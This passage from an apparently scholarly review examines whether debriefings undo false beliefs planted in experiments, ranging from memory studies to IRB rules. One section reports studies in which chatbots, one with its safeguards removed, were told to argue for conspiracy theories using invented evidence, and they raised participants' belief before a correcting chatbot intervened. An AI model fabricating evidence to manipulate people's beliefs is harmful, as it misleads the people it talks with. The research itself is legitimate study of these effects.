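The debriefing hardly changed the difference in mood between excluded and included players. Excluded players who had read it felt better than those who had not by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but the 95 per cent intervals run from a slight worsening to an improvement of about 0.7 standard deviations. Included players who had read it were also in a slightly better mood, which partly explains why the difference persisted. The researchers had also hoped to test whether debriefing restored self-esteem, but they could not because exclusion did not lower it in either study.

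Fifty-two students from the second study answered a follow-up questionnaire, half of them within about 11 hours. On a five-point scale of how much the game still occupied or upset them, excluded players averaged 2.03 and included players 1.61. The difference suggests that the effect lasted beyond the session, though both averages are near the bottom of the scale and over 40 per cent of the students did not reply. Miketta had similarly found in her thesis that debriefings did not restore well-being after false negative feedback that threatened people's self-worth, and that the after-effects lasted a day or longer.

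These results are about mood, and the students may have had no false belief left, although ticking a box does not prove that someone believes a statement. A better reason to separate mood from belief is that the distress may never have depended on believing in the other players. Miketta and Friese cite research by Zadro and colleagues suggesting that Cyberball can hurt just as much when people know from the start that they are playing against a computer. If so, a debriefing that removes the belief would not remove the cause of the distress, which is that the students were ignored for four minutes.

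### From beliefs about oneself to beliefs about the world

The Cyberball result therefore provides little evidence about whether people go on believing a false news story. It matters for misinformation studies mainly when the false content is frightening or humiliating, because a reader may accept the correction and still be upset.

The firefighter experiments are more relevant. They show that a belief can outlast a full admission by the experimenters even when it isn't about the person who holds it and rests on only two cases. They also suggest that a false belief is more likely to persist if participants have to explain the claim before they learn that it is false. Asking people to write down why a rumour might be true, or to discuss it with someone, may make the later debriefing harder.

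Anderson and colleagues could tell students only that the evidence about firefighters was invented. They did not know whether risk-takers make better firefighters, so they never told the students that their conclusion was wrong. Experimenters who show participants a false story about a vaccine can also say that the claim is false and give the actual safety record. A good debriefing may therefore remove more of a specific false belief than perseverance experiments suggest.

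The revised outcome debriefing is harder to apply to beliefs about the world. It works by telling people that the test measured nothing, which researchers cannot say about vaccines or elections. The nearest equivalent is to withdraw every invented detail, including any experts, studies or statistics, as well as the main claim. A process debriefing should be easier to apply, because the reasons false beliefs persist are not specific to beliefs about oneself. However, the 1975 comparison tested it only on judgements of personal ability.

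People also draw wider conclusions from a false claim, and the firefighter result applies most directly to these. A reader of the contact-tracing story from the Irish study might accept that the app's programmers had no known link to Cambridge Analytica, yet leave with a new suspicion that the health service is careless with personal data. While she believed the story, she may have thought of other reasons for that suspicion, some of them true. The debriefing refutes the story but doesn't address the suspicion, and a researcher who measures only belief in the story will miss it.

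## How much of a planted belief remains after debriefing?

Several teams have measured what people believe after a debriefing, some within minutes and others up to a year later. Greene and Murphy concluded that debriefing works, while Clayton and colleagues concluded that standard debriefings often fail. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the debriefings differed in how much information they included and the researchers used different comparison groups.

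### A standard debriefing and vaccine hesitancy

The vaccine experiment by Clayton and colleagues gives the clearest estimate of a residual effect because it randomly assigned participants to see either misinformation or placebo material. After a standard debriefing, vaccine hesitancy was still 8.4 percentage points higher in the misinformation group than in the placebo group, which is 59 per cent of the original 14.3-point effect.

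Sampling error makes these figures uncertain. The 95 per cent interval runs from 2.7 to 14.1 points for the residual effect (standard error 2.9) and from −1.2 to 13.0 points for the reduction (standard error 3.6).

The whole interval for the residual effect lies above zero, so the study is good evidence that this debriefing did not fully undo the effect of the false information. The size of the reduction is much less certain. It could be anywhere from zero to 13 points, which is about nine tenths of the original effect. Using the same standard errors, the share remaining could be anywhere from about a fifth to all of it, so the 59 per cent estimate is very rough.

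Clayton and colleagues argue that participants kept much of their false belief, mainly because the reduction after debriefing was not statistically significant. But even if debriefing had removed half of the effect, the reduction would have had only about an even chance of being significant in this experiment. The comparison with the placebo group is better evidence for their conclusion, and so are their two later studies of an improved debriefing. In both studies, the standard version had no discernible effect on the accuracy of people's beliefs.

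The vaccine result covers only the first few minutes after the debriefing. The median participant finished the survey in a little over six minutes, and the researchers did not contact anyone again. The result also concerns hesitancy, which could outlast belief in the particular claims people had read.

The companion experiment on election fraud is less informative because the fraud claims had no detectable effect in the full sample for the debriefing to undo. The debriefing's failures among Republicans are weaker evidence because they come from only part of the sample. The two experiments together had 1,827 participants, recruited through Lucid, a supplier of online survey samples.

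Standard debriefings did better with non-political myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres. Clayton and colleagues used the same three-group design with 1,739 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and all their estimates were in the direction of more accurate beliefs. They think debriefing worked better here because few people hold strong prior views about toilets. That is plausible, but the participants came from a different source and the claims differed in other ways too. For example, one sentence can correct the toilet myth, whereas hesitancy about a vaccine can rest on many beliefs at once.

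### Debriefings that do not name the falsehood

A vague debriefing can fail even when participants have no political stake in the answer. Greenspan and Loftus showed 373 undergraduates a 45-second video in which a woman in a grey jacket shouts at a man and a thief takes a wallet from his bag. About three quarters of the students then answered questions that contained two false details, a red jacket and a stolen camera. In a typical debriefing, read aloud, a research assistant told these students that the study had contained misinformation and why, but not which details were false.

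Five days later, the misled students still gave the false answers more often than students whose questions had contained no false details. Of those who had accepted the red jacket in the first session, 75 per cent chose it again, and 63 per cent of those who had accepted the camera did the same. However, every misled student had been debriefed, so this study cannot separate the effect of debriefing from that of several days of forgetting.

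In a second study, with 439 students, Greenspan and Loftus solved that problem by randomly assigning students to read the false details or not, and to get no debriefing, a typical one or an enhanced one. The enhanced debriefing explained how memory errors arise and specifically corrected the false detail about the stolen item, but did not mention the jacket. The table shows how strongly reading a false detail predicted giving the false answer about eight days later, on a scale where zero means no association.

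| False detail | No debriefing | Typical debriefing | Enhanced debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red jacket (never named) | .19 | .17 | .17 |
| Stolen camera (named only in the enhanced debriefing) | .38 | .31 | .04 |

The typical debriefing left most of the effect in place. This is not very surprising, because a student told only that some details were false has no more reason to doubt the red jacket than anything else she remembers. The enhanced debriefing removed the detectable effect of the camera but did not reduce that of the jacket in the same students. Of those who had accepted the camera in the first session, 18 per cent chose it again after the enhanced debriefing, compared with 65 per cent after the typical one.

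The 18 per cent figure comes from only about 27 students, and the researchers did not vary which detail they named, so the camera may have been easier to correct. The students had also watched the video themselves, so a student who learns that the camera was false may recover her own memory of the wallet. A reader of false news usually has no such memory to recover.

### Invented news stories, a week and six months later

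Greene and Murphy gave their Irish news readers a much more specific debriefing, which showed each invented story again and corrected it. In a follow-up a week later, 1,547 people rated the truth of the stories, said whether they remembered the events from outside the study, and reported what they intended to do about coffee, spicy food, vaccination and the contact-tracing app.

Readers gave stories they had been debriefed about a slightly lower truth rating than stories they were seeing for the first time, but they were more likely to think they remembered the events. For an invented story about a whistleblower at a vaccine company, 7.1 per cent of those who had seen it the week before reported a memory, against 2.1 per cent of first-time readers. The differences for the other three stories were about 4 to 5 percentage points. These figures exclude answers that mentioned the previous week's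 survey, so some people seem to have remembered the story but forgotten where they had read it.

These comparisons show whether debriefed people are more likely to believe the story when they see it again than people reading it for the first time. They are less useful for measuring how much of the belief remains, because people must read an invented story before they can rate it, so the first-time readers had just seen the false claim without a correction. A lower rating among debriefed readers shows that the debriefing outweighed any credibility the story gained from repetition, but they may still believe it more than someone who had never heard it.

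The questions about intentions avoid this problem. Participants answered them at the start of the follow-up, before reading any stories, so those who had not seen the app story the week before still knew nothing about it. The stories each person saw were also assigned at random. People who had seen the relevant story did not differ significantly from those who had not in their intentions to download the app, get vaccinated or eat spicy food. Those who had seen an invented story about coffee protecting against severe COVID-19 intended to drink slightly less coffee than those who had not.

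This is some of the best evidence for detailed debriefing. However, the stories had changed intentions very little, so a complete failure of the debriefing might have been hard to detect.

The same article also reports a less encouraging result from the end of the follow-up, when the researchers told everyone that they had invented all four stories and asked once more what people believed. Of the roughly 1,500 people who answered, 22 per cent still said they believed the contact-tracing story, including some who had now read the correction twice. For the other three stories, the figure was between 5 and 7 per cent. Some people may have misread the question, which asked them to choose among four combinations of memory and belief. But the contact-tracing story had been by far the most convincing from the start, and these answers suggest that some people who found it convincing still believed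 it after the researchers said they had made it up.

*Fool Me Twice* (Murphy, Loftus and colleagues, 2020) tested a similar debriefing after six months. In May 2018, a week before Ireland's referendum on abortion, the researchers showed people an invented story that either the Yes or the No campaign, depending on the version, had to destroy illegal, foreign-funded posters. The debriefing showed readers the story again under the word "FALSE" and told them to ignore it when deciding how to vote. In November, the researchers showed one of the two versions to 630 of these people and to 474 new recruits.

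Fourteen per cent of the returning participants said they remembered the events, compared with 21 per cent of the recruits. Including people who believed the story without remembering it raises the figures to 22 and 30 per cent. On the face of it, the debriefing had left people eight percentage points less likely to remember or believe the story than if they had never taken part.

Suspicion of the survey explains at least part of that difference. Returning participants knew that these researchers invented news stories. When the researchers then warned everyone that some of the stories might be fake, 66 per cent of the returning participants and 62 per cent of the recruits picked out the poster story, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When asked how they had spotted the fakes, only 5 per cent of the returning participants who answered mentioned having seen the story in the earlier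 survey.

The debriefing also seems to have removed political bias only for the version of the story it corrected. Among returning participants who saw exactly the same version again, 13 per cent remembered the event, whether it discredited their own side or the side they opposed. Others saw the same accusation made against the opposite campaign. Of these, 23 per cent remembered the event when it discredited the side they opposed, compared with 8 per cent when it discredited their own.

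### Implanted childhood memories

In the experiment by Greene and colleagues, debriefing removed most of the false memories and beliefs about participants' own childhoods. Participants spent two interviews trying to recall getting lost in a shopping centre. By the end, about two thirds of the 123 participants said they remembered the event or believed it had happened. The interviewer then explained over a video call that the researchers had made it up, and described how false memories form. Immediately afterwards, 14 per cent still remembered or believed it. Three days later, 12 per cent of the 101 people who answered a follow-up survey did.

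This is a large drop, though some of the beliefs may have been shallow. In the follow-up, 17 per cent said they had definitely or probably exaggerated or gone along with the interviewer. People may also have gone along with the debriefing, since the interviewer had just told them the right answer. To reduce this pressure, a researcher who had not interviewed the participants sent the follow-up survey, and the rate of belief was still low. The experiment lacked comparison groups that were not debriefed or never heard the suggestion.

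Of the eight people who still believed in the event right after the debriefing, none thought that the researchers or the relative had lied, but four thought that the relative was mistaken. Another participant explained, "It's the type of thing that would have happened." Students in the firefighter study reasoned similarly after they learned that their evidence was invented. People whose memories of the event were clearer and easier to recall were more likely to keep them.

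In *Rich false memories of autobiographical events can be reversed* (2021), Oeberst, Wachendörfer and colleagues interviewed students three times and suggested that two plausible but invented childhood events had happened to them. With mild suggestion, 27 per cent of the reports counted as false memories, and with heavy suggestion 56 per cent did. The interviewers then reminded students that a memory can come from photographs or family stories, and that repeated interviews can create false ones. These reminders lowered the rates to about 15 and 25 per cent, roughly where they had been at the first interview. A year after a full debriefing, the rate was 5 per cent.

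Greene and colleagues report that, on a broader measure, about a quarter of the participants in that one-year follow-up still either remembered the false event or accepted that it had happened. The study cannot show how much of the decline the debriefing caused, because the students also had a year to forget the interviews or ask their parents.

Some of the surviving beliefs may have been true. Two participants in the shopping-centre study still remembered and believed the event after three days, and both appeared to be thinking of a different occasion from the one in the researchers' story.

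People no longer believed most of the other memories that survived in that study, but these memories may still do some harm. In *Memories people no longer believe in can still affect them*, Burnell, Nash and colleagues (2022) found that 106 of 377 people could describe a memory they had stopped believing, and that some belief in these memories remained. But those people had believed their memories for nine years on average before they stopped, so the finding may not apply to a memory a researcher implanted two weeks earlier.

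### Why the conclusions differ

The table sets out the main differences between the tests.

| False content | What the debriefing told people | Delay | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine misinformation | Some of the content was false | Minutes | Saw placebo material | Hesitancy 8.4 points higher |
| Two details of a theft | The study contained misinformation | 5 to 8 days | Read no false details | False answers still more common |
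| COVID-19 stories | Which stories were false, with corrections | 1 week | Reading the story for the first time | Truth rating 3 points lower |
| Referendum story | Which stories were false | 6 months | New recruits reading the story for the first time | Memory or belief 8 points lower |
| Lost in a shopping centre | Which event was false, and how false memories form | 3 days | None | Memory or belief down from about 66% to 12% |
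| Other childhood events | Full debriefing after reminders about false memory | 1 year | None | False memories down to 5% |

The tests that found a clear residual effect used vague debriefings and compared debriefed participants with a group that had never seen the false content. The tests with results more favourable to debriefing mostly used specific debriefings and lacked such a group. From this pattern alone, it is hard to tell whether specific debriefings work better or only looked better because the comparisons were weaker.

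The second theft study helps to separate these explanations because it had both a specific debriefing and a group that never read the false details. A falsehood that the debriefing named no longer had a detectable effect, while one it didn't name still did. The intentions of the Irish news readers fit this pattern. The amount of detail in the debriefing is therefore probably one cause of the difference, though the evidence comes from one minor detail in a video and from four stories with weak effects.

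Political content probably matters too, but it cannot explain the disagreement alone. Debriefing appeared to work in the study of the abortion referendum, a subject at least as political as a vaccine. But the election fraud claims were already circulating, while the Irish researchers invented their stories, which should make those stories easier to correct.

The delay before a test can bias its result in either direction. Immediately after a debriefing, people know what the researchers want them to say, which should make the debriefing look more effective than it was. This makes the residual effect in the vaccine experiment more striking. After six months, people may have forgotten both the false story and its correction. Participants in the referendum study had not forgotten everything, since 70 per cent of those who returned remembered a true story they had also seen in May, compared with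 44 per cent for a similar story they had not seen then. Even so, a low rate of false belief after a long delay does not show that the debriefing worked in the first week, when someone might have voted or decided about a vaccine.

Drop-out is a bigger problem for some studies than others. Greene and Murphy started with 4,228 people, 2,282 of whom gave a valid email address, and analysed answers from 37 per cent of the original sample. Murphy and colleagues followed people who had volunteered for a year-long project. By contrast, Greenspan and Loftus kept over 80 per cent of their students in both of their studies. People who resented the deception or did not believe the correction may have been less willing to come back, which would make the debriefing look more effective than it was.

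Researchers also exclude participants who don't pay attention. This is sensible for testing whether a debriefing works on people who read it, but an ethics committee would want to know what happens to everyone who saw the false claim, including those who clicked past the correction.

### More accurate, or just more suspicious?

In both Irish news studies, debriefed people were also less likely to be fooled by new invented stories. In the referendum study, 9 per cent of returning participants and 16 per cent of new recruits said they remembered a new false story in which Facebook apologised for selling voters' profiles to Russian campaigners.

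A debriefing would benefit participants if it taught them to recognise false news. But people can also reject more false stories by doubting all news, and someone who stops believing accurate reports about vaccines is no better off. Researchers therefore have to check whether belief in true stories falls too.

Murphy and colleagues included two new true stories. Returning participants were less likely than recruits to remember critical comments by the Pope (15 per cent against 25), a drop at least as large as the one for the false Facebook story. But the two groups were equally likely to remember people leaving flowers and messages at a mural in Dublin (79 and 78 per cent). The researchers suggest that suspicion affected the mural story less because more people had heard about it. If so, general suspicion would most affect true stories that people know little about. However, these questions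 measured memory, and someone who does not recall the Pope's comments has not necessarily rejected them as false.

In the COVID-19 study, the average truth rating across true and false stories did not change significantly between sessions. Since ratings of false stories fell, ratings of true stories probably did not. People also reported remembering true stories about as often as before. But they became no better at using their memories to tell true stories from false ones, on a measure that combines correct memories of true stories with false memories of invented ones. That measure should have improved if people were rejecting more false stories while still recognising the true ones. The measure is imprecise, however, because each person saw only two new stories of each kind in the second session.

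Participants' greater suspicion may not extend beyond the researchers' own surveys. In both studies, the follow-up clearly came from the people who had invented the earlier stories, so participants had good reason to be on guard. Researchers could test this better by showing participants true and false stories some weeks later, in what looked like an unrelated study by someone else.

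## What makes a debriefing work better?

In the theft experiment, the debriefing removed the detectable effect of the one false detail it named. Two research teams did more than name what was false. One had participants read a full fact-check and then affirm that they had seen false information. The other used one conversation with an AI chatbot to plant false beliefs and a second to correct them. Participants' answers changed a great deal in both cases, but it is less certain that the false claims stopped influencing them.

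### A fact-check and an affirmation

Clayton and colleagues first changed only the timing of the debriefing. Standard debriefings tend to come at the very end of a survey, so in late 2022 the researchers moved theirs to directly after the questions that measured the misinformation's effect. The earlier debriefing worked for Democrats but not in the full sample.

Their enhanced debriefing kept the early timing and added a comprehensive correction, written like a journalist's fact-check. After reading it, participants had to click "I affirm" below a statement that they knew they had seen false information "for the purpose of this research". The statement also repeated the correction. People who had read misinformation about the origins of COVID-19, for example, affirmed that there was "no evidence that COVID-19 was created in a Chinese lab".

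Clayton and colleagues tested this procedure twice between May and July 2023, first with 2,789 people and then with 1,983 in a replication. Both times it made people's beliefs more accurate by over two points on a seven-point scale, an effect size of 1.25. The standard debriefing had no discernible effect.

This is a very large effect for a page of text. Walter and Murphy's average for corrections of political claims (r = .15) is equivalent to about 0.3 standard deviations, roughly a quarter as large. Either the procedure is unusually effective, or the ratings partly reflect something other than belief.

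Clayton and colleagues write that they can bring participants "back to baseline", but a gain of two points probably takes many people past it. A false claim in a short survey is unlikely to move the average person two points on a seven-point scale, so much of the gain must come from changing what participants thought before the study.

That is a benefit if the claim is plainly false, but less clearly so if the evidence is disputed. Scientists and intelligence agencies have disagreed about whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. Someone who affirms that there is no evidence of the virus being "created" in a laboratory may think this rules out an accident too. Researchers who ask people to affirm a statement about the world during a debriefing have to word it at least as carefully as they word the research paper.

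### Belief or compliance?

Participants in the enhanced debriefing read the right answer, formally endorsed it and then reported their beliefs to the same researchers, all within a few minutes. Some may have given the answer the researchers obviously wanted. The failure of the standard debriefing does not rule this out, because a vague statement that some content was false doesn't tell people which answer the researchers want.

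Clicking the button is poor evidence of what a participant believes. The button's first sentence is about the study, and a person can sincerely affirm that researchers showed her something false while still suspecting that it was true. The sentence about COVID-19 is only that there is no evidence, which she can also accept while remaining suspicious. Because participants had to click the button and had no alternative, we can't tell from a click whether someone changed her mind or just wanted to finish the survey.

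Some evidence suggests that people do not simply repeat what a debriefing tells them. After debriefing, some of the Irish readers still said they believed the contact-tracing story, and belief in the implanted childhood memories stayed low when someone other than the interviewer asked. But neither debriefing required people to affirm the correction, so these results provide little evidence about how affirming it affects later answers.

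Clayton and colleagues did not test whether any change in belief lasted. They leave open whether participants "sincerely and/or durably" changed their beliefs, and suggest following people over time. A follow-up that seemed to come from another research team could include questions whose answers depend on the belief, without asking about it directly, like those in the warehouse-fire experiments. For example, a survey about vaccines could ask people to explain why a neighbour might refuse one.

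Requiring people to affirm the correction may still be worth keeping. A compulsory click makes the correction harder to skip by accident, and endorsing a statement may help people remember it. The experiments cannot show whether the click has either effect, because everyone who had to affirm the correction had also read the fact-check. Separating the two would have required a third group that read the fact-check without having to click.

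### Correcting what an AI system has argued

A fixed text can refute a claim that every participant has read, but not the different claims that come up when each participant has a separate conversation. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in four studies with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*.

Each participant described a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot instructed to argue either for or against the theory. In the first two studies, the instructions also allowed the chatbot to lie and invent evidence. After up to ten messages, participants rated the theory again.

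People who had heard the case for the theory then went through a correction in two stages:

1. A written disclosure explained that the study was about AI persuasion and that the chatbot might have given them false or misleading information. They had to pass a comprehension check showing they understood that some of its statements were false.
2. They had a second conversation, with a chatbot that had the full text of the first one, including the instructions to persuade. The researchers told it to identify the specific false claims, correct each in as much detail as possible and avoid judging the participant. It had to deal with all of them in its opening message, after which the participant could reply or, having sent one message, leave.

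Participants then rated the theory for a third time. One was initially 49 per cent confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and 99 per cent confident after a conversation in which the chatbot gave fabricated evidence. After the correction, which explained, among other things, that the trails behind aircraft are condensation, the participant's confidence fell to 10 per cent.

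Most people moved much less than this. The table gives the average changes in the first two studies. Study 1 (1,092 people) used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and Study 2 (814 people) used the standard version.

| Average change in belief, in points out of 100 | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Heard the case for the theory: after the conversation | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| Same people: from then until after the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
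| Same people: from the start of the study to the end | −5.8 | −3.2 |
| Heard only the case against the theory: after the conversation | −12.1 | −12.9 |

(The first two rows do not add up exactly to the third because the estimates come from slightly different statistical models.)

### Did the correction undo the effect?

Costello and colleagues conclude that in Study 1 the correction "more than undid" the effect of arguing for the theory, since people ended up believing it less than when they arrived. They had no group that skipped the persuasion, explaining that in earlier experiments people who talked with a chatbot about something unrelated hardly changed their minds. If that held here, a participant's starting belief is a reasonable estimate of what she would have believed without the study, and in both studies the net effect after the correction was to lower belief. On average and in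 the short run, participants did not leave more convinced of a conspiracy theory than they came, which should be fairly reassuring to an ethics committee.

But people could end below their starting point even if the false arguments still influenced them. The correction withdrew those arguments and also made a detailed case against the theory. Such a case lowered belief by about 12 points in Study 1 and 13 in Study 2 in people who had heard nothing in the theory's favour. If the correction was equally persuasive and the false arguments no longer had any influence, belief should have fallen by about the same amounts from the starting point in people who went through both conversations, but it fell by only 5.8 and 3.2 points.

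The shortfall is 6.3 points in Study 1, nearly half of the original increase, and 9.7 points in Study 2, about four fifths of the original increase. Chance is unlikely to explain these shortfalls, since the published margins of error imply 95 per cent intervals of roughly 3.6 to 8.9 points and 6.8 to 12.6 points. Costello and colleagues do not make this comparison. It is inferred from their figures and assumes that the correction was as persuasive as a conversation with a chatbot that argued only against the theory.

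That assumption could easily be wrong. The correcting chatbot had to rebut particular false claims, while the other chatbot could use whatever argument suited the participant best. Participants could end the correction sooner, and they may have been tired by then. They had also just learned that a chatbot had misled them, which gave them good reason to discount the next one. Any of these would make the correction less persuasive and produce a shortfall even if the false arguments no longer had any influence.

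Other features of the design could hide lasting influence. The researchers had told participants that they had heard false claims, and had checked that they understood this, so some may have reported less belief than they felt. People who had just become more confident also had more room for their belief to drop. The correction lowered belief by more than the case against the theory did on its own, so it probably removed at least some of the belief that the false arguments had added. The data are compatible with anything from very little to most of that added belief remaining.

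In Study 4, Costello and colleagues corrected both groups. They report that the correction reversed the increase in belief among people who had heard the case for the theory and preserved the decrease among those who had heard the case against it. Comparing the two groups' final beliefs is better than comparing either group's with its starting point, because both groups were corrected. It would still not isolate the effect of the false arguments, since the case against the theory may also have a lasting effect. To do so, researchers could give another group the same rebuttals without the false arguments, and compare its final beliefs with those of the people who had heard the case for the theory.

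The correction could also have failed for some people without this showing in the averages. In Study 1, the case for the theory raised belief by at least 40 points in 7 per cent of those who heard it, and some of them may have left much more convinced than when they arrived.

### Effects measured only before the correction

In Study 1, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who had heard the case for the theory, and by 0.37 among those who had heard the case against it. The researchers measured this trust right after the first conversation, but not again after participants learned that the chatbot had misled them. Their trust may have returned to its earlier level or fallen well below it. Extra trust or new distrust could affect how they use chatbots afterwards.

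The same is true of beliefs about other conspiracies. Participants answered 15 questions about conspiracies in general before and after the first conversation. In an exploratory analysis, the chatbot's arguments for one theory slightly increased belief in others it had not discussed. The correction dealt with the false claims in the conversation, so it may not have changed a participant's new impression that governments often hide things.

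The correction could also leave some of the chatbot's arguments unanswered. Many of its claims were accurate but misleading, and an instruction to correct false claims does not clearly cover those.

### How long does a correction last?

Participants in the conspiracy studies gave their final rating straight after the second conversation. The best available evidence on whether the effects last comes from experiments in which chatbots argued people out of beliefs they already held.

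The main study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), found that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent, and that the reduction was still there two months later. The exact figures warrant some caution because *Science* has issued an expression of concern, which Phelan summarises in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. They told the journal that corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size, and *Science* was evaluating this when it issued the notice. In September 2026 they published corrected data for 2,094 people.

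*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reports another experiment, run with 789 Americans in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some of them discussed their suspicions with a chatbot that argued against those suspicions. The researchers surveyed participants again after a second assassination attempt. Those who had had that conversation had about half the odds of the control groups (interval 0.31 to 0.84) of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about the new attempt. This suggests that a rebuttal can have some effect beyond the claim it addresses.

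Neither experiment began by inducing a false belief. Debriefed participants have heard a persuasive false case and a persuasive correction within half an hour, and may later forget either. If they forget the correction sooner, some of the false belief could return, even though the same correction would have had a lasting effect on someone who never heard the false case. Testing this requires following up people who have heard both.

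### Which part of the correction matters?

Costello and colleagues did not ask for a rating between the written disclosure and the second conversation, so they cannot say how much each contributed. An experiment on antisemitic conspiracy theories suggests that the detail matters. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reports that 1,224 adults who endorsed such a theory were split into three groups. One group discussed the theory with a chatbot that argued against it, and a control group talked to the chatbot about working from home. According to the ADL, a second control group was told only that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counter-arguments. Discussing the theory substantially reduced belief relative to the control groups.

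This comparison imperfectly resembles the one between an enhanced and a standard debriefing. Telling someone that her belief is dangerous may annoy her, and it gives her less reason to change her mind than a researcher admitting that he made up the evidence.

The rebuttal may not need to come from a chatbot. In an experiment with 955 people, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025, *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*) found that the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when people thought they were talking to a human. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of the variations. Researchers who showed everyone the same two false stories can therefore probably write a good fact-check instead of using a chatbot.

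A chatbot is more useful when every participant has heard different claims, but it can make mistakes. In Study 1 of the conspiracy experiments, the same model, without safeguards, misled participants and then corrected them. It had also made some false claims when arguing against conspiracy theories. Researchers who use automated corrections should check a sample of the transcripts and contact anyone who received a correction that was wrong.

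### A model debriefing

The table lists what a researcher could include in a debriefing about a false claim, based on the evidence so far. The right-hand column shows whether researchers have tested each component on its own or whether its support comes from tests of a combined procedure or from research outside debriefing.

| Component | Separate evidence in a debriefing? |
|---|---|
| Debrief directly after the last measurement | Yes, but it did not help in the full sample |
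| Name every false claim | Yes, for one detail in a video |
| Withdraw the invented support for it, such as a fake test or study | Yes, for beliefs about one's own ability |
| Refute each claim in detail | No, only in combination with other components |
| Give the true explanation, where there is one | No, but it helped in the warehouse-fire experiments |
| Explain that false beliefs tend to persist, and why | Yes, for beliefs about one's own ability |
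| Explain why the study needed deception | No |
| Ask participants to acknowledge the correction | No, only in combination with other components |
| Let them say that they are not convinced | No |

Some components are worth including even if they do little to correct false beliefs. Early debriefing reaches people before they close the survey, and researchers owe participants an explanation for the deception. Explaining how false beliefs persist should not replace saying what was false, since a similar explanation in the second theft study did not correct the false belief about the red jacket.

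For the contact-tracing story, the text might run like this:

> Earlier you read that the programmers behind the contact-tracing app had worked with Cambridge Analytica. That story is false. We made it up, and there is no known link between the app and that firm. We did not warn you because we wanted to learn how people react to false news, and a warning would have changed your reaction. Stories like this can still affect people after they learn the truth, often because the story reminded them of other reasons to be suspicious. If this story made you less willing to use the app, or less trusting of the health service, we ask you to consider whether you would feel the same if you had never read it.

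If the researchers know who did write the app, they should add that, along with a source that participants can check. They could then replace the single "I affirm" button with a question asking whether the participant now thinks the story is true, false or uncertain. Some people will probably choose "true" or "uncertain", which will make the debriefing look less successful than a compulsory affirmation would. But before those people leave the survey, the researchers can offer them more evidence or a conversation with a member of the team.

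## What do research rules and review boards require?

The full model debriefing includes more than any of the main rules require. In the United States, the central rules for research with people are the Common Rule, a policy shared by federal agencies and published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). The Common Rule does not contain the word "debriefing".

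The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency carries out, supports or regulates. It defines research as systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The rule usually doesn't cover a company that funds its own study of how well its chatbot persuades customers, although state law or company policy may impose similar duties.

### Two routes for a study that deceives

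The Common Rule normally requires researchers to explain a study's purposes and foreseeable risks before anyone agrees to take part. A study that only works if participants don't know they are being told false claims can avoid this requirement in two ways.

One is to ask an institutional review board (IRB) to alter the consent process or waive it. The board must find that the study meets five conditions:

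1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to participants.
2. It could not practicably go ahead without the change to consent.
3. If it uses identifiable information, it could not practicably use anonymous information instead.
4. The change will not adversely affect participants' rights and welfare.
5. "Whenever appropriate", participants will receive additional pertinent information afterwards.

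Research poses minimal risk if the probability and magnitude of the anticipated harm or discomfort are "not greater in and of themselves than those ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in routine physical or psychological examinations or tests. People disagree about whether planting a false belief stays within that limit.

The fifth condition is the closest the Common Rule comes to requiring a debriefing. The board decides when it is appropriate to give participants more information after the study and what information is pertinent. A sentence about the study's purpose might satisfy the condition, even if the researcher never identified any of the false claims.

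Read literally, the rule makes it easier to justify not asking for consent at all than asking for it without disclosing the deception. If a board only alters consent, participants must still receive the information that a reasonable person would want before deciding whether to take part, and many people would want to know that a chatbot is going to lie to them. If the board waives consent altogether, the same five conditions apply, but this requirement does not.

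The other route is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults. These must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact. The researcher must also have no reason to think that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles amid noise and dividing a small sum of money. If the study deceives participants about its nature or purposes, the exemption applies only if they were told beforehand that they would be unaware of these or misled about them, and agreed to this. This is known as authorised deception.

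| | Altered or waived consent | Exemption for benign interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on harm | Minimal risk | Harmless, and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact |
| Must participants agree in advance to be misled? | No | Yes, if the study misleads them about its nature or purposes |
| Must they receive further information afterwards? | "Whenever appropriate" | No |
| Does a board review the study? | Yes | No, except in some cases to check privacy |

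So a study that takes the first route doesn't need participants to agree to the deception in advance, and one that takes the second doesn't need to debrief them. An advisory committee to the US Department of Health and Human Services wrote guidance on the exemption (HHS, 2017), which recommends only that researchers consider debriefing "as appropriate".

### The questions in order

The committee condensed the exemption into ten questions. If a university team with federal funding wanted a chatbot to tell people falsehoods about a vaccine, a board would need to ask roughly the questions below, which group the committee's ten together and add the rest of the Common Rule.

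1. **Does the Common Rule cover the study?** Here it does, because of the funding.
2. **Are the participants adults who know that they are in a study and have agreed to it?** People who do not know they are taking part cannot agree, so an experiment like the University of Zurich's test of AI-written comments on Reddit would not qualify for the exemption.
3. **Will the study mislead them about its nature or purposes, and have they agreed to that in advance?**
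4. **Is the intervention brief?** The committee's limit is a few hours on a single day. A ten-minute conversation passes easily, but a chatbot that talked to people every evening for a fortnight would not.
5. **Does the study collect only spoken, written or recorded responses?** Typed answers are fine. Heart-rate readings from a wristband are not.
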